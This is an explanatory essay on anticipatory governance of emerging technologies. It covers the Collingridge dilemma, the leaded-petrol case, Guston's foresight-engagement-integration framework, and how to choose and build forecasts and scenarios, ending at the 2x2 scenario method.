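# Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies: how scenarios and public deliberation inform decisions made under uncertainty

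## What anticipatory governance is for, and when it should begin

Anticipatory governance is a way of managing an emerging technology while it is still in development, its uses and effects are unsettled, and people can still change its course. Practitioners write several accounts of how the technology could develop, discuss them with scientists, officials and members of the public, and use what they hear to choose rules, funding and safeguards. American social scientists worked out most of the approach in the 2000s, when the United States government was spending heavily on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Researchers have since applied it to other fields, including human gene editing and generative artificial intelligence. The term also has a separate use, introduced by a former White House official, for the reform of government planning in general.

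### The Collingridge dilemma

Anticipatory governance addresses a problem that David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy at Aston University, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, a society could change it easily but knows too little about the harm it will do to justify intervening. Later the harm is clear, but by then factories, habits and livelihoods have grown up around the technology. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

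Leaded petrol is a useful example. Sutton's *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel* dates its discovery to December 1921, when Midgley announced that traces of lead stopped engines from knocking, the premature ignition that wastes power and damages the engine. Dropping the additive then would have cost almost nothing. Within two years it was on sale. In 1924 workers who handled the concentrated additive went mad and died, and in 1925 the US Public Health Service held a conference on it. Yandell Henderson, professor of physiology at Yale, told the delegates that lead was as grave a threat to public health as infectious disease. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* reports that he expected "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that the fuel would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government recognised the danger.

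The Public Health Service observed that no federal law allowed it to stop interstate shipments of the lead additive, even if it proved injurious, and sales went ahead. The scientist Robert Kehoe came to dominate research on lead in the environment, and the official threshold for safe exposure, which was based on his findings, turned out to be wrong. By the time the US Environmental Protection Agency moved against leaded petrol in the 1970s, engines and refineries had been designed around the fuel for half a century and had to be changed. The agency acted partly because lead clogged the new catalytic converters. Leaded petrol stayed on sale somewhere in the world for about a hundred years.

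The case does not fit the dilemma perfectly. Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous, but in 1925 nobody could demonstrate that exhaust fumes harmed ordinary people, and no public body had the power to act on a strong suspicion. Henderson predicted the course of events about as well as anyone could have, and it made no difference. A better forecast would not have helped him much, but a law, a wider set of experts and a ready alternative fuel might have.

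Collingridge's own remedy was to choose technologies that a society could tolerate being wrong about. Where nobody can tell what a correction would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, and many small plants to a few enormous ones, even if they were somewhat less efficient. He also wanted more than one technical option available at any time. He worried that forecasts could fulfil themselves through what he called the hedging circle. Energy planners assume generous growth in demand, "just in case", and build power stations to meet it. Consumers then adjust to the plentiful supply, demand grows, and the forecast looks sound. Genus and Stirling read him as a sceptic about anticipatory decision-making, which is awkward for its advocates, who often cite him.

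*Ethics Readiness of Technology* (Eline de Jong, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that flexibility is enough on its own. Engineers who want to design an adaptable technology must already have some idea which problems it may have to adapt to, so they still need foresight. In practice, flexibility is often reduced to a periodic evaluation. Some harms also leave no time for adjustment. A large quantum computer, for example, could undermine the encryption that protects today's communications, and an adaptable design would not remove that ability. Anticipatory governance tries to combine foresight with flexibility by looking ahead to find out which options are worth keeping open.

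### A capacity with three parts

The usual definition of anticipatory governance comes from David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University. His *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) describes "a broad-based capacity extended through society" that can act on many kinds of input to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". Capacity is the most important word, because a country without people, money and habits for this work must improvise them each time, as the United States did in 1925. "Through society" includes laboratories, firms, museums and city councils as well as ministries. The closing phrase sets a deadline in response to Collingridge's dilemma, since a technology becomes harder to control as it becomes established.

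Governance here means more than government. Arguments about new technologies tend to swing between what Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, called "doing" and "banning", that is, between letting industry proceed and calling for a moratorium. The options in between include licences, liability rules, patents, treaties, technical standards, testing regimes, codes of conduct, public education and protest. Guston also counted the laboratory as a place of governance, since researchers' choices there can settle matters that regulators never get the chance to reopen.

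*Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) identifies three parts of the capacity: foresight, engagement and integration.

Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures. People need material to discuss when a technology does not yet exist, and the nanotechnology products on the market at the time gave little hint of the revolution that governments believed they were paying for. Guston's centre in Arizona therefore wrote short scenes about future nanotechnology products from the scientific literature, asked researchers to remove technical mistakes, and sent the scenes to classrooms and discussion groups. It also ran a workshop with a laboratory that was building a table-top device to find signs of disease in blood, urine or saliva before symptoms appear, and the researchers changed the focus of their work afterwards.

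Engagement brings members of the public and affected groups into the discussion. The centre's most ambitious attempt was the National Citizens' Technology Forum of spring 2008, in which lay people at six sites across the United States deliberated about nanotechnology and human enhancement. It followed the model of the Danish consensus conference, in which a panel of citizens questions experts and writes its own judgement. On a smaller scale, a monthly science café in Phoenix paired a natural scientist with a social scientist or humanist in front of 40 or 50 people. Engagement shows what people who will live with a technology want it to protect and what they would refuse, which technical expertise cannot show.

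Integration brings those considerations into the work of scientists and engineers as they do it. In one project, ten doctoral students carried out twenty laboratory studies across North America, Western Europe and East Asia, working with the scientists as well as observing them. Guston reported that the scientists typically became more aware of the social side of their choices, changed some laboratory practices and stayed in touch after the studies ended.

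Foresight, public engagement and social science in the laboratory work poorly on their own. Citizens asked about an unfamiliar technology need foresight to show them several ways it might develop, and a social scientist in a laboratory needs public engagement to learn what people value. The Arizona researchers therefore insisted on doing all three together. They also tried this outside the laboratory, when two of them worked with the Phoenix planning department on the city's long-term plan, writing scenarios of urban development and taking them to neighbourhoods. Guston directed the centre whose work he was describing, so his account is strong evidence that such exercises are feasible and that some scientists responded to them, but not that nanotechnology turned out better.

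### Where the idea came from

The idea of anticipatory governance predates the term. In 1945 Detlev Bronk, later president of the US National Academy of Sciences, told Congress that social scientists should work alongside natural scientists so that many problems "may not arise in the first instance". In *Future Shock*, the futurist Alvin Toffler called for an "anticipatory democracy" in which large numbers of citizens would help steer technological change. Ramos (2014), in *Anticipatory Governance*, describes dozens of American projects that tried this in the 1970s, bringing together hundreds of citizens, community leaders and policymakers at a time, and in a few cases thousands, to debate the future of a state or region.

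Anticipatory governance developed more directly from real-time technology assessment, which Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed in 2002. Older technology assessment tried to forecast an invention's consequences, if necessary as a set of probabilities, and then left policy choices to politicians. Real-time assessment runs alongside the research, so its findings reach scientists before they have finished their work. In Arizona it became four programmes. One mapped research through publication and patent data, another surveyed the public and scientists, a third built scenarios and ran deliberations on them, and the last checked whether the scientists' outlook and practice had changed.

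The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003 funded a research programme on societal questions and obliged the large federally funded nanoscience centres to address them. It also required that societal concerns be integrated into research and that the public give regular input. Congress wanted to avoid repeating old mistakes, and Bosso (2016) describes a wider wish among those who wrote about nanotechnology to consider social concerns earlier than with previous technologies, before any irreversible damage. The National Science Foundation first planned a single centre on nanotechnology in society, at about $13 million. It then split the award, giving Arizona State $6.2 million and the University of California, Santa Barbara, $5 million for 2005 to 2010. As a result, Arizona State dropped two of its four planned research themes, including the one on environment, health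 and safety.

By 2010 the programme behind both centres already had an end date. Anticipatory governance is meant to be a "capacity extended through society", but its best-developed example depended on one grant line. Guston listed the need for large, lasting funding among the serious obstacles to the idea.

Leon Fuerth, a former national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, used the term "anticipatory governance" for a different project in a 2011 article, *Operationalizing Anticipatory Governance*. He wrote about the executive branch of the US government, which tends to notice slow-building problems late and then divide them among departments that cooperate badly. He wanted to tie foresight directly to policymaking, manage and budget for missions that cross departmental lines, and build in feedback so that officials could see how a policy was doing and adjust it. The problems need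 not involve technology. Ramos describes a similar approach called integrated governmental foresight, with examples from Britain, the Netherlands and Singapore, where one programme scans for early signs of risk on behalf of the whole government.

Fuerth's version includes officials with the authority to act but has little place for the public, while the Arizona version includes the public and scientists but struggles to find anyone obliged to listen to them. Guston himself asked who would run a national citizens' forum with the aim of directly influencing policy. Veterans of the 1970s projects had already learned this, and Ramos passes on their advice to bring policymakers in from the start and build ties with the bureaucracy. Anyone planning an exercise today probably needs officials with authority as well as the public and scientists.

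Responsible innovation, a neighbouring movement that became part of European research policy, covers much of the same ground. Genus and Stirling give its four qualities as anticipation, inclusive deliberation, reflection on purposes and motives, and responsiveness, which means that researchers and funders actually change direction in response to what they learn. The first two correspond closely to foresight and engagement, and reflection is much of what integration tries to produce. Responsiveness has no counterpart among the three Arizona activities, which supply reasons to change course but leave open who must act on them. Genus and Stirling also complain that practitioners of responsible innovation often work on how to introduce a technology that someone else has already chosen, and say too little about who is accountable for the choice. Critics have similarly charged that anticipatory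 governance's closeness to nanoscience made it complicit. Guston replied in 2014 that bringing in excluded voices might not be a complete answer but would push technology in a more humane direction.

### What it aims at

Anticipatory governance tries to find out early what is at stake and for whom. It tries to keep options open, in Collingridge's sense, so that a society does not come to depend on a single design before anyone has compared it with others. It brings in people whom technical decisions usually leave out, partly because they have a claim to be heard and partly because they notice different things. It also prepares institutions, so that some agency has the legal power and the staff to act when a worry turns out to be justified. In the case of leaded petrol, this preparation was at least as lacking as the other three elements.

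Anticipatory governance aims at readiness rather than accurate prediction. Guston traced the word "anticipation" to Latin roots meaning "beforehand" and "to take into possession", and tied it to capability. Because people can be ready for several things at once, foresight offers multiple plausible futures, meaning futures that could happen given what people know now, without claiming how likely they are. An exercise whose scenarios all fail to come true may therefore still have succeeded, if it led a laboratory to test for a hazard or a ministry to close a gap in the law. This makes the work harder to judge, and suspicion is fair, since people whose predictions were wrong can also claim that they never meant to predict.

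### When to start

The first practical decision is when to begin. *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) quotes a condition for this, citing a 2015 article by Brent Mittelstadt, Bernd Carsten Stahl and N. Ben Fairweather. The technology should be far enough along for a meaningful discussion of what it is and how people will first use it, while its later implications remain uncertain. Otherwise, participants may have nothing concrete to discuss or be consulted about a matter that is already settled.

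De Jong offers a way to locate that window, starting from technology readiness levels, a scale originally developed by NASA that runs from 1 for basic research to 9 for a product on the market. In her view, it is never too early for ethics, though it can be too early for particular questions. She sorts these questions into two groups. One concerns the outcomes of a technology, such as who will gain or suffer from a given use. The other concerns the meaning people already attach to it, in the promises, fears and funding pitches that circulate while the technology barely exists.

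| Stage of development | What people can know | What is worth discussing |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1–3, basic research to proof of concept | Little; whether and when it will work is still open | Who is making the promises, what they assume, and who will bear the effects without having a say |
| Levels 4–6, testing and prototypes | What the devices look like and their likely first uses | Scenarios about the consequences of particular uses, along with the earlier questions |
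| Levels 7–9, demonstration in real settings to sale | Real effects begin to appear | Detailed effects, safeguards and conditions of use |

The condition that Kieslich and colleagues quote fits the middle row best. De Jong's test case, quantum technology, shows why a single start date for a whole field is usually a mistake. She places quantum computing and quantum communication at levels 1 to 3, and quantum sensing, which uses the same physics for very precise measurement, somewhere between the middle and the top of the scale. A scenario workshop on "quantum" would therefore be premature for computing and communication and nearly late for sensing. Her scale is a reasoned proposal, but nobody has yet compared exercises held at different levels to see which did more good.

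The readiness scale also measures only the engineering. Leaded petrol went from discovery to sale in under two years, so the middle row lasted only months. Generative artificial intelligence was already late on the scale when Kieslich and colleagues asked news consumers, content creators and technology developers in the European Union to write stories about its effects on news five years ahead. Products were already available, and in a 2023 survey 85 per cent of responding news organisations had experimented with them. But the European Union's AI Act was still a draft that could be changed, and the researchers could ask their participants about a transparency rule that legislators had not yet adopted.

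The timing of an exercise should depend on the state of both the technology and the decisions about it. The time is right when someone can describe at least one early use in concrete terms, informed people still disagree about where the technology leads, and some body with the power to act has yet to decide. The third criterion is an addition to the published condition, because an exercise that meets only the first two may produce good discussion without informing a decision.

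Some signs suggest that it is too early for scenarios. Nobody can say who would use the technology first, or where, and specialists disagree about whether it can work at all. Every worry depends on two or three further breakthroughs, and participants start to treat these as certain, which is the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's objection to much speculative ethics. Participants rely on the promoters' brochures because they have nothing else to react to. Starting too soon wastes effort and can divert attention from present problems. De Jong, following the technology-assessment scholar Armin Grunwald, also points out that early ways of talking about a technology shape later debate. At this stage it is better to examine the promises themselves, as in the top row of the table, and leave scenarios for later.

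De Jong allows one exception, which is that even an unlikely scenario may deserve serious attention early if the possible harm is vast. Encryption is an example, because replacing it across an economy takes years and must begin before a computer that can break it exists.

Signs that governance is starting too late appear mostly in investment and in how people talk about the technology. Firms have sunk capital into plants that can do only one thing, and rivals compete to perfect the same design instead of trying others. Officials ask how to introduce the technology and no longer whether to. The evidence comes from a handful of experts who work for its makers, as it did with lead. Collingridge's studies of nuclear power, high-rise housing and large irrigation schemes found that technologies are hard to correct when they have long lead times, large units and heavy capital costs, and depend on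 special infrastructure. The chance to influence such a technology will end sooner than its readiness level suggests, so organisers should start towards the early end of the range and accept that their scenarios will be vaguer.

Starting early means working with less evidence. Brey (2017) notes that the ethics of emerging technologies has only speculation to go on, without the data about existing products and uses that the ethics of established technologies can draw on. The usual way to reduce this problem is to start with a small exercise and repeat it as the facts come in, and the OECD's framework for emerging technologies also treats monitoring and revision as part of the work. Collingridge thought scrutiny should go on for as long as debate is possible, including for technologies that have already taken hold. Late action can still be worthwhile, as it was when engineers and regulators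 took lead out of petrol fifty years after Henderson's warning.

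## Choosing what to claim about the future

Organisers have to decide whether their claims about the future will concern what is probable, plausible, merely possible or wanted. An analyst studying household robots, which several firms are developing, could make a claim of each kind. She could put the probability that one European home in ten will own one by 2035 at, say, 30 per cent. She could call it plausible, without attaching a number, that insurers might ask for the recordings such robots make. She could warn of the mere possibility that the robots will one day be conscious. Or she could argue for a future she wants, in which no recording ever leaves the house.

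Probable, plausible, possible and wanted claims have different uses. The probable claim helps a ministry decide how much to spend on inspections, and anyone can check it in 2035. The plausible claim gives a regulator a reason to look at insurance law now, but waiting will not refute it, because even if insurers never ask for the recordings, they might have done so. The merely possible claim gives people little to act on. The wanted claim makes no prediction, and people who reject it have to explain what they would prefer. Problems arise when organisers produce one kind of claim and their sponsors read it as another, for example when a minister asks which of four plausible stories is most likely and someone picks one.

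### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

What organisers can honestly claim about the future depends on how much anyone knows about it. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. The science policy researcher Andy Stirling extended this distinction in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (2012). He asks how confident people are about what could happen and, separately, how confident they are about the probability of each outcome. Together, the answers define four conditions of knowledge.

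Under risk, people feel sure of both how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. Airline safety comes close to this. Aircraft of familiar types make enormous numbers of flights and investigators record the accidents, so a regulator can multiply the chance of a crash by the harm it would do.

Under uncertainty in Knight's strict sense, people can list the possible outcomes but have no firm basis for assigning them probabilities. For example, cryptographers can describe in detail what would follow if someone built a quantum computer large enough to break today's encryption, but they have no set of past cases from which to calculate the chance that one will exist by 2040.

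Ambiguity is disagreement about the outcomes themselves, including which of them matter and what counts as harm. Stirling's example is genetically modified crops, where much of the dispute is about which effects matter rather than how likely an agreed harm is. One person is thinking of human health, another of rural livelihoods and another of who owns the seed. Ambiguity can remain after the event, because two people could agree on every fact about a harvest and still disagree about whether the crop had done any damage.

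Under ignorance, people can be confident of neither the possible outcomes nor their probabilities, and the harm that occurs may be one nobody had listed. Halogenated hydrocarbons, a family of chemicals that includes the old refrigerator coolants, seemed inert and benign until scientists found that they were damaging the ozone layer. More careful estimates of the recognised dangers would not have helped. Stirling notes that the early warnings came from outside formal risk assessment.

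He does not offer these conditions as objective grades of knowledge. Two competent people can place the same technology under different ones, so it helps to ask participants at the start where they would place it and why. Their answers often show that a dispute about numbers is really about what to count.

Experts tend to treat everything as risk, because sponsors want a number. In a 2010 article in *Nature*, Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies, one of the most mature fields of quantitative comparison. Many gave a tiny range of uncertainty or none, so an official who had commissioned only one study could have seen a firm result. Yet the studies' results differed by many orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies.

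According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*, the philosopher Dominic Roser argues that the line between risk and uncertainty makes no practical difference, because policymakers almost always have subjective probabilities of some kind and should use even poor ones if they are the best available. Stirling grants that people can assign probabilities under uncertainty, but he denies that these add up to a single authoritative value. The two positions can be combined, because Roser's advice suits the person deciding and Stirling's suits the experts who report to her. A minister may reasonably act on her own rough odds, but she will choose them badly if her advisers average their estimates without showing her where they disagree.

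Most emerging technologies involve several of these conditions at once. Analysts often speak of deep uncertainty, meaning that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, how causes lead to effects, or how to value the outcomes. Officials may not welcome advice that acknowledges it. In 1999 Stirling and his colleagues mapped how leading science advisers ranked the options for genetically modified crops, and how each ranking depended on the adviser's framing of the choice. Civil servants told him that such results would be "absolutely no use". The responsible minister, Mo Mowlam, liked having the alternatives laid out when she finally saw them. This is a single anecdote from one of the method's developers, but it is a reason for organisers to ask decision-makers directly what they can use.

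### Three kinds of scenario

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson, Höjer and colleagues, 2006) classifies scenarios by what the user needs to know, which makes its scheme the most useful of the many in futures studies for planning an exercise. Predictive scenarios answer the question "What will happen?", explorative scenarios "What can happen?", and normative scenarios "How can a specific target be reached?"

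FoAM's *Scenario methods*, a practitioners' wiki, lists two types each of predictive, explorative and normative scenarios. Predictive scenarios can be forecasts, which follow the expected course of events, or what-if scenarios, which work out the result of a specified change, such as a ban on cameras in household robots. Explorative scenarios can be external, covering only forces the user does not control, or strategic, adding policies the user might adopt. For a city council, chip prices belong in an external scenario and a local licensing scheme in a strategic one. Normative scenarios can be preserving, where adjusting present arrangements is enough to reach the target, or transforming, where those arrangements prevent that. If the target is that no recording leaves the house, a preserving scenario might rely on stricter labelling and a transforming one on robots that work without any connection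 to their maker.

Normative scenarios often use backcasting, in which people describe a desirable future and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it. Several groups can each start from their own preferred future, which helps when they disagree about what is desirable.

Börjeson and her colleagues count forecasts as scenarios, though they admit that early scenario writers such as Herman Kahn would have objected. In anticipatory governance, a scenario is usually explorative, meaning a short, internally consistent story of how a future could come about, offered for discussion and not as a forecast.

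*Managing uncertainty*, a review of scenario work on food systems, notes that projections usually take less time to produce than other kinds of scenarios. However, they perform poorly over long periods and can miss changes in social and economic conditions or a transformation of the whole system. Exploratory scenarios consist mostly of narrative, usually supported by model results, and suit problems whose uncertainties a model cannot handle.

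Choosing explorative scenarios does not remove uncertainty. Nanayakkara, Diakopoulos and Hullman (2020), in *Anticipatory Ethics and the Role of Uncertainty*, compare a team writing scenarios to a statistician building a small model of society, and they use election deepfakes (convincing fake audio or video of real people) to show how the scenarios can go wrong. The team may have a fact wrong, for example by assuming that true information spreads faster online than false information, which would make all its scenarios misleading. It may also leave something out, such as social media, and so miss the main way a fake would spread. Chance adds further uncertainty, since nobody can know beforehand whether a particular video will catch on.

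More research, and conversations with people who have run for office, will reduce the errors of fact and the omissions, but nothing will reduce the element of chance. Nanayakkara and colleagues also point out that researchers have an incentive to expect good things from their own inventions, and doubt that researchers should do this work alone.

### Four approaches to anticipation

Teams may write the same kind of scenario to narrow down what is coming or to prepare people for surprise. To sort out these purposes, Karlijn Muiderman and three colleagues reviewed 144 articles, chiefly on climate and sustainability, in a 2020 paper. They recorded each article's conception of the future, recommendations for the present and aims. The review, reprinted in Muiderman's *The Anticipatory Governance of Sustainable Futures* (2022), distinguishes four approaches.

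| Approach | Assumption about the future | Recommended action now | Ultimate aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable futures | People can partly know and manage it by studying past patterns | Expert planning, with early warning of unlikely but severe events | Reduce future risks |
| Plausible futures | Several futures could happen, and nobody can rank them or reduce them to one | Build the capacity to respond, with scientists, officials and the public taking part | Steer through uncertainty, reconsidering the course on the way |
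| Pluralistic futures | Different groups imagine fundamentally different worlds | Bring groups together to imagine alternatives and begin working towards them | Create new and more radical futures |
| Performative futures | Every claim about it is a political act with effects in the present | Examine whose interests a claim serves and which choices it closes off | Expose the politics of such claims |

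Fuerth's reform of government planning fits mainly under probable futures, and Guston's capacity "extended through society" fits under plausible ones. Advocates of both accept that the future is complicated, but they disagree about how far study can reduce the uncertainty. A government that expects study to reduce it will buy data and models, while one that does not will spend more on training people and opening up the discussion.

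Advocates of pluralistic futures complain that both approaches are too timid. People judge plausibility from their present circumstances, so a future that would require great change tends to look implausible, however attractive. The complaint matters most to groups that present arrangements serve badly. A partial answer is that people who want a particular future need to describe a route to it, but do not have to show that it is coming. Others can then test whether each step is plausible.

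The performative approach works better as a check on the other three than as a way of running an exercise, since a critic who has exposed the politics of a forecast still has to recommend something. The check is worth making because claims about the future can change what they describe, as the self-fulfilling energy forecasts in Collingridge's hedging circle did. Muiderman cites the phrase "climate emergency", which may make socially and politically problematic technologies seem legitimate. Before publishing a scenario, organisers can ask who would benefit if everyone came to expect it.

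Muiderman treats the four as ideal types and found that practitioners usually mix them. The thesis examines climate planning in West Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia and Central America, and studies twelve exercises in detail. Even where people had explored an uncertain and contested future, the policies that followed were rather technocratic and oriented towards prediction. Officials often fitted participants' visions into existing policy frameworks without changing the frameworks. The evidence comes from climate policy, but the likely reason, that ministries plan around targets and budget lines, applies to new technology too. An organiser who wants the final policy to reflect several futures has to agree with the sponsor, before the first workshop, on a form of policy that can accommodate them.

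### Why "possible" is too wide

People who give up on predicting the future still cannot consider everything that could happen, because there are too many possibilities. In *Future value change*, Jeroen Hopster, a philosopher at the University of Twente, discusses this problem for moral values, which can change as much as a technology does over its lifetime. Hopster borrows an example from John Danaher, who has proposed a systematic study of the values people might hold in future. The example is a world in which people recognise only one good, the pleasure of scratching their knees. Such a world is logically and physically possible, but it would not be sensible to plan for it.

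Hopster's remedy begins with real possibilities, meaning whatever could still happen given the actual state of the world at a particular moment. Logical possibilities never change, but real ones come and go with events, and something far-fetched can become close within a few years. Real possibilities also depend on the concrete situation. In 1925 a federal ban on leaded petrol was a remote prospect in the United States because the necessary law did not exist. A country whose health ministry could already stop shipments would have been much closer to a ban, even with the same chemistry and the same fears.

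Nobody can see every real possibility, so Hopster proposes that analysts work with realistic possibilities, which are their best judgement of the real ones. A realistic possibility must be compatible with what people already know. Far-fetched scenarios can also pass that test, so he asks for some positive support as well, such as a well-understood mechanism that would produce the outcome, or a precedent. A precedent counts because what has happened before could, other things being equal, happen again. Slow mass poisoning by leaded exhaust fumes would have qualified in 1925 because the mechanism was known. The test does not require a probability, and nobody could have given a credible one at the time.

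The test also admits some possibilities that a neater approach would exclude. Danaher suggested limiting the range of future values using the goods philosophers already recognise, such as friendship, knowledge and health. Hopster replies that history has been less orderly. Sustainability became a widely endorsed value only in the late twentieth century, privacy has shifted from a physical notion to one about information, and chastity has lost much of its moral weight in the West. He would therefore take the limits from the historical record, and he expects values to shift mostly in response to the problems societies face.

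Even so, the list of realistic possibilities may be too long to use. Hopster suggests first asking which changes would do the most harm, and then which of those are realistic. He takes the idea from climate science. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rated a collapse of the Atlantic Gulf Stream this century as highly unlikely. Hopster thinks it probably still belongs among the realistic possibilities, and the damage would be enormous, so a government that ordered its list by likelihood could overlook one of the things it most needs to know. Engineers who find a harmful and realistic change should make their designs adaptable enough to cope with it.

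Requiring positive support also helps in arguments about precaution. *The Idea of Precaution* examines the thesis that people have a duty to prevent possible damage even when they know only that its probability is greater than zero. Taken literally, this duty covers almost any harm someone can imagine. Requiring the harm to also have a known mechanism or a precedent would make the duty manageable.

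Hopster's test can exclude real possibilities that people don't yet know enough to support. Before chemists worked out how halogenated hydrocarbons attack ozone, a strict panel would have rejected the possibility of such damage because it had no known mechanism or precedent. Organisers can keep rejected possibilities on file and reconsider them when new evidence appears. The test still depends partly on likelihood, because Hopster counts a possibility as less realistic the harder it is to bring about. The word "plausible" is also ambiguous about likelihood. Guston uses it for futures that could happen, without ranking them, while Philip Brey, another Twente philosopher, defines a plausible future as one with a non-negligible likelihood. A panel should agree on one meaning before it starts sorting possibilities.

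### Brey's case for forecasting

Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, calls ignorance of the future the central problem for the ethics of emerging technologies. Past speculation about technology has often been wrong, and ethicists who speculate badly spend their time on issues that never arise. But ethicists who refuse to look ahead have nothing to contribute while a technology's design can still be changed. He therefore wants them to reduce their ignorance through methodologically sound forecasting.

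Brey considers a safer, "generic" approach, in which the analyst discusses only features that will appear in nearly every version of the technology. People knew early on, for example, that nuclear energy would produce radioactive waste however engineers developed it. Such claims need little speculation, but they leave out issues that come from particular products and uses. Brey prefers forecasting, to the extent that it is reliable, because it can also cover those issues.

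His own method, anticipatory technology ethics, divides the subject into three levels and uses different evidence at each. At the technology level, the analyst learns about the basic techniques from engineers. The artifact level covers the products and procedures that may result, and the application level covers their use by particular people for particular purposes. Because engineers alone cannot provide enough evidence for the last two levels, the analyst collects existing forecasts and then surveys or convenes a wider group that includes historians, sociologists and marketing experts. Company documents and even science fiction may supply ideas, as long as somebody checks whether they are feasible. Ideally, the work predicts which products and uses will appear in each field, from healthcare to defence, and when.

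The analyst then compares each item with a checklist of harms, rights, justice and well-being. Brey turns each value into observable conditions so that this comparison is possible. For example, he treats information privacy as people's ability to control access to personal information about themselves, so the analyst asks whether a household robot's owner is likely to keep that control. The analyst then judges how serious each issue is, how likely it is to matter and which other values it conflicts with. This analysis can lead to advice for designers, a division of responsibilities and policy recommendations.

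Brey and Hopster disagree less than their terms suggest. Brey uses "forecasting" to cover expert panels and scenario methods as well as forecasts in the narrow sense, which give the probability that a defined event will happen by a certain date. He also tells ethicists to pay special attention to uses that could cause harm or injustice, and to make their own forecasts where general ones neglect such uses. Brey and Hopster still differ over likelihood. Brey wants to know which issues will probably arise, because attention is scarce. Hopster suspects that trying to find this out may be futile, at least for changes in values.

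There are good arguments both for and against choosing scenarios by likelihood. A set of four scenarios leaves out nearly every possible future, and organisers who refuse to discuss likelihood must still choose somehow, perhaps by picking whatever makes a good story. But if they choose by likelihood alone, they will leave out rare disasters first.

Brey later took a more moderate position. In his 2017 survey of the field, he accepted that reliable predictions are often out of reach and that foresight now usually aims at possible and plausible futures. He expected foresight to be more reliable over the next one to five years than over thirty, and more reliable where firms are already planning specific products. On that basis, he was fairly confident that household robots would reach the market, and that they would bring new privacy risks if their makers designed them to store personal information.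 He thought nobody could reliably know whether conscious robots would exist within thirty years. He also conceded that no one had thoroughly tested foresight methods, so the case for forecasting depends on how accurate forecasters prove to be.

For cases where foresight fails, Brey points to Ibo van de Poel, who treats the introduction of a technology as a social experiment and asks whether that experiment is acceptable. Van de Poel's thirteen conditions include that the organisers contain the hazards as far as they reasonably can, that a democratically legitimate body approves, and that the people affected are properly informed. The organisers introduce the technology step by step so that everyone can learn from the early stages.

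### A rule of choice

Organisers should start with the decision, such as approving a budget, writing a rule or allowing a trial, and find out what the decision-maker could do with each kind of claim. They can then choose a kind of claim based on the evidence, the time available and whether the outcome can be reversed. This approach combines the advice of Stirling, Hopster and Brey, and it rests more on their arguments than on tests comparing the kinds of claim.

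What to claim about the future depends first on the evidence and then on whether people agree about what would be good. If people agree on what would count as harm, and there is a record of similar cases or firms have already announced their products, a forecast with a range that reflects the uncertainty is most useful. If people can name the possible outcomes but not how likely they are, several plausible scenarios are better, because the decision-maker can check how a policy would do in each. If they disagree about what would be good, it is too early to calculate, and the exercise should begin with the futures that different groups want.

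Forecasts become less useful the further off the effects are, and Brey's five years is a reasonable point at which to become suspicious of them. The choice also depends on how soon the decision must be made. A committee with two weeks cannot run a proper scenario exercise, but it can list the technology's generic features and commission a quick projection.

Reversibility can outweigh other considerations in choosing what to claim about the future. Stirling suggests asking how reversible a path's effects would be if it proved to be a mistake, and how easily the industries and institutions behind it could change direction. If a mistake would be easy to undo, a rough forecast or a small trial is enough. If the harm would be grave and permanent, decision-makers should consider any realistic possibility of it, even when forecasters call it unlikely.

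| Decision | Situation | Suitable claim |
|---|---|---|
| How many inspectors to hire for a product going on sale soon | Good records or announced plans; agreed harms; a few years ahead | A forecast with a stated range |
| What a licensing law should cover | Nameable uses, unknown odds; ten years or more ahead | Several plausible scenarios |
| Whether to fund a technology that divides opinion | Disagreement about what would be good | Wanted futures, with the steps that lead to each |
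| Whether to take a step that nobody can undo | A mechanism or precedent for grave harm | Realistic worst cases, whatever their likelihood |
| Whether to permit a small local use | Little evidence; easy to stop | A modest claim about what the trial could reveal |

The table omits futures that are merely possible. They can help people think more freely in a discussion, but they should not influence a decision until somebody has found a mechanism or a precedent for them. When people suspect they have not thought of the main danger, claims about outcomes will not help much, and the money is better spent on keeping several technical options available.

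Some decisions need two kinds of claim. A government preparing for quantum computers might start replacing its encryption because of a realistic worst case and use forecasts to decide which systems to replace first. Muiderman's findings suggest that forecasts will gradually come to dominate such a mixture. A simple precaution is to label every statement in the briefing as a forecast, a plausible scenario, a worst case or a wish, and to keep the labels when somebody shortens it for the minister.

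## Building the scenarios

Organisers who have chosen plausible scenarios usually build them on a two-by-two grid. They pick two forces that are important but hard to foresee, make them the axes, and write a story for each of the four quadrants. FoAM's *2x2 Uncertainty* places the technique in the approach of the Global Business Network, a scenario consultancy. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, note that researchers call it the "standard" approach to scenario planning, yet practitioners differ considerably in how they interpret it, even within one school. Anyone who commissions a two-by-two should therefore ask the consultants which steps they will follow.

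### From a question to a grid

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual by the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science) for officials with little or no experience of futures work, starts with a scoping question that sets the subject and how far ahead to look. In one of its examples, a team that asks only about the future of the car is likely to miss wider changes in how people travel. GO-Science suggests looking past the next election, ten to twenty years ahead or more.

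The team then lists drivers, the forces that could shape how the technology develops. This takes a workshop of about two hours with at least six people, who work through political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental headings so that engineers, for example, do not list only technology. Each driver should have a direction, because "sustained economic growth in China" is more informative than "the economy". Participants often know too few drivers outside their own field, so it helps to bring in outsiders or prepare a list. If ten people each write up one sign of change a week, the team will have sixty after six weeks.

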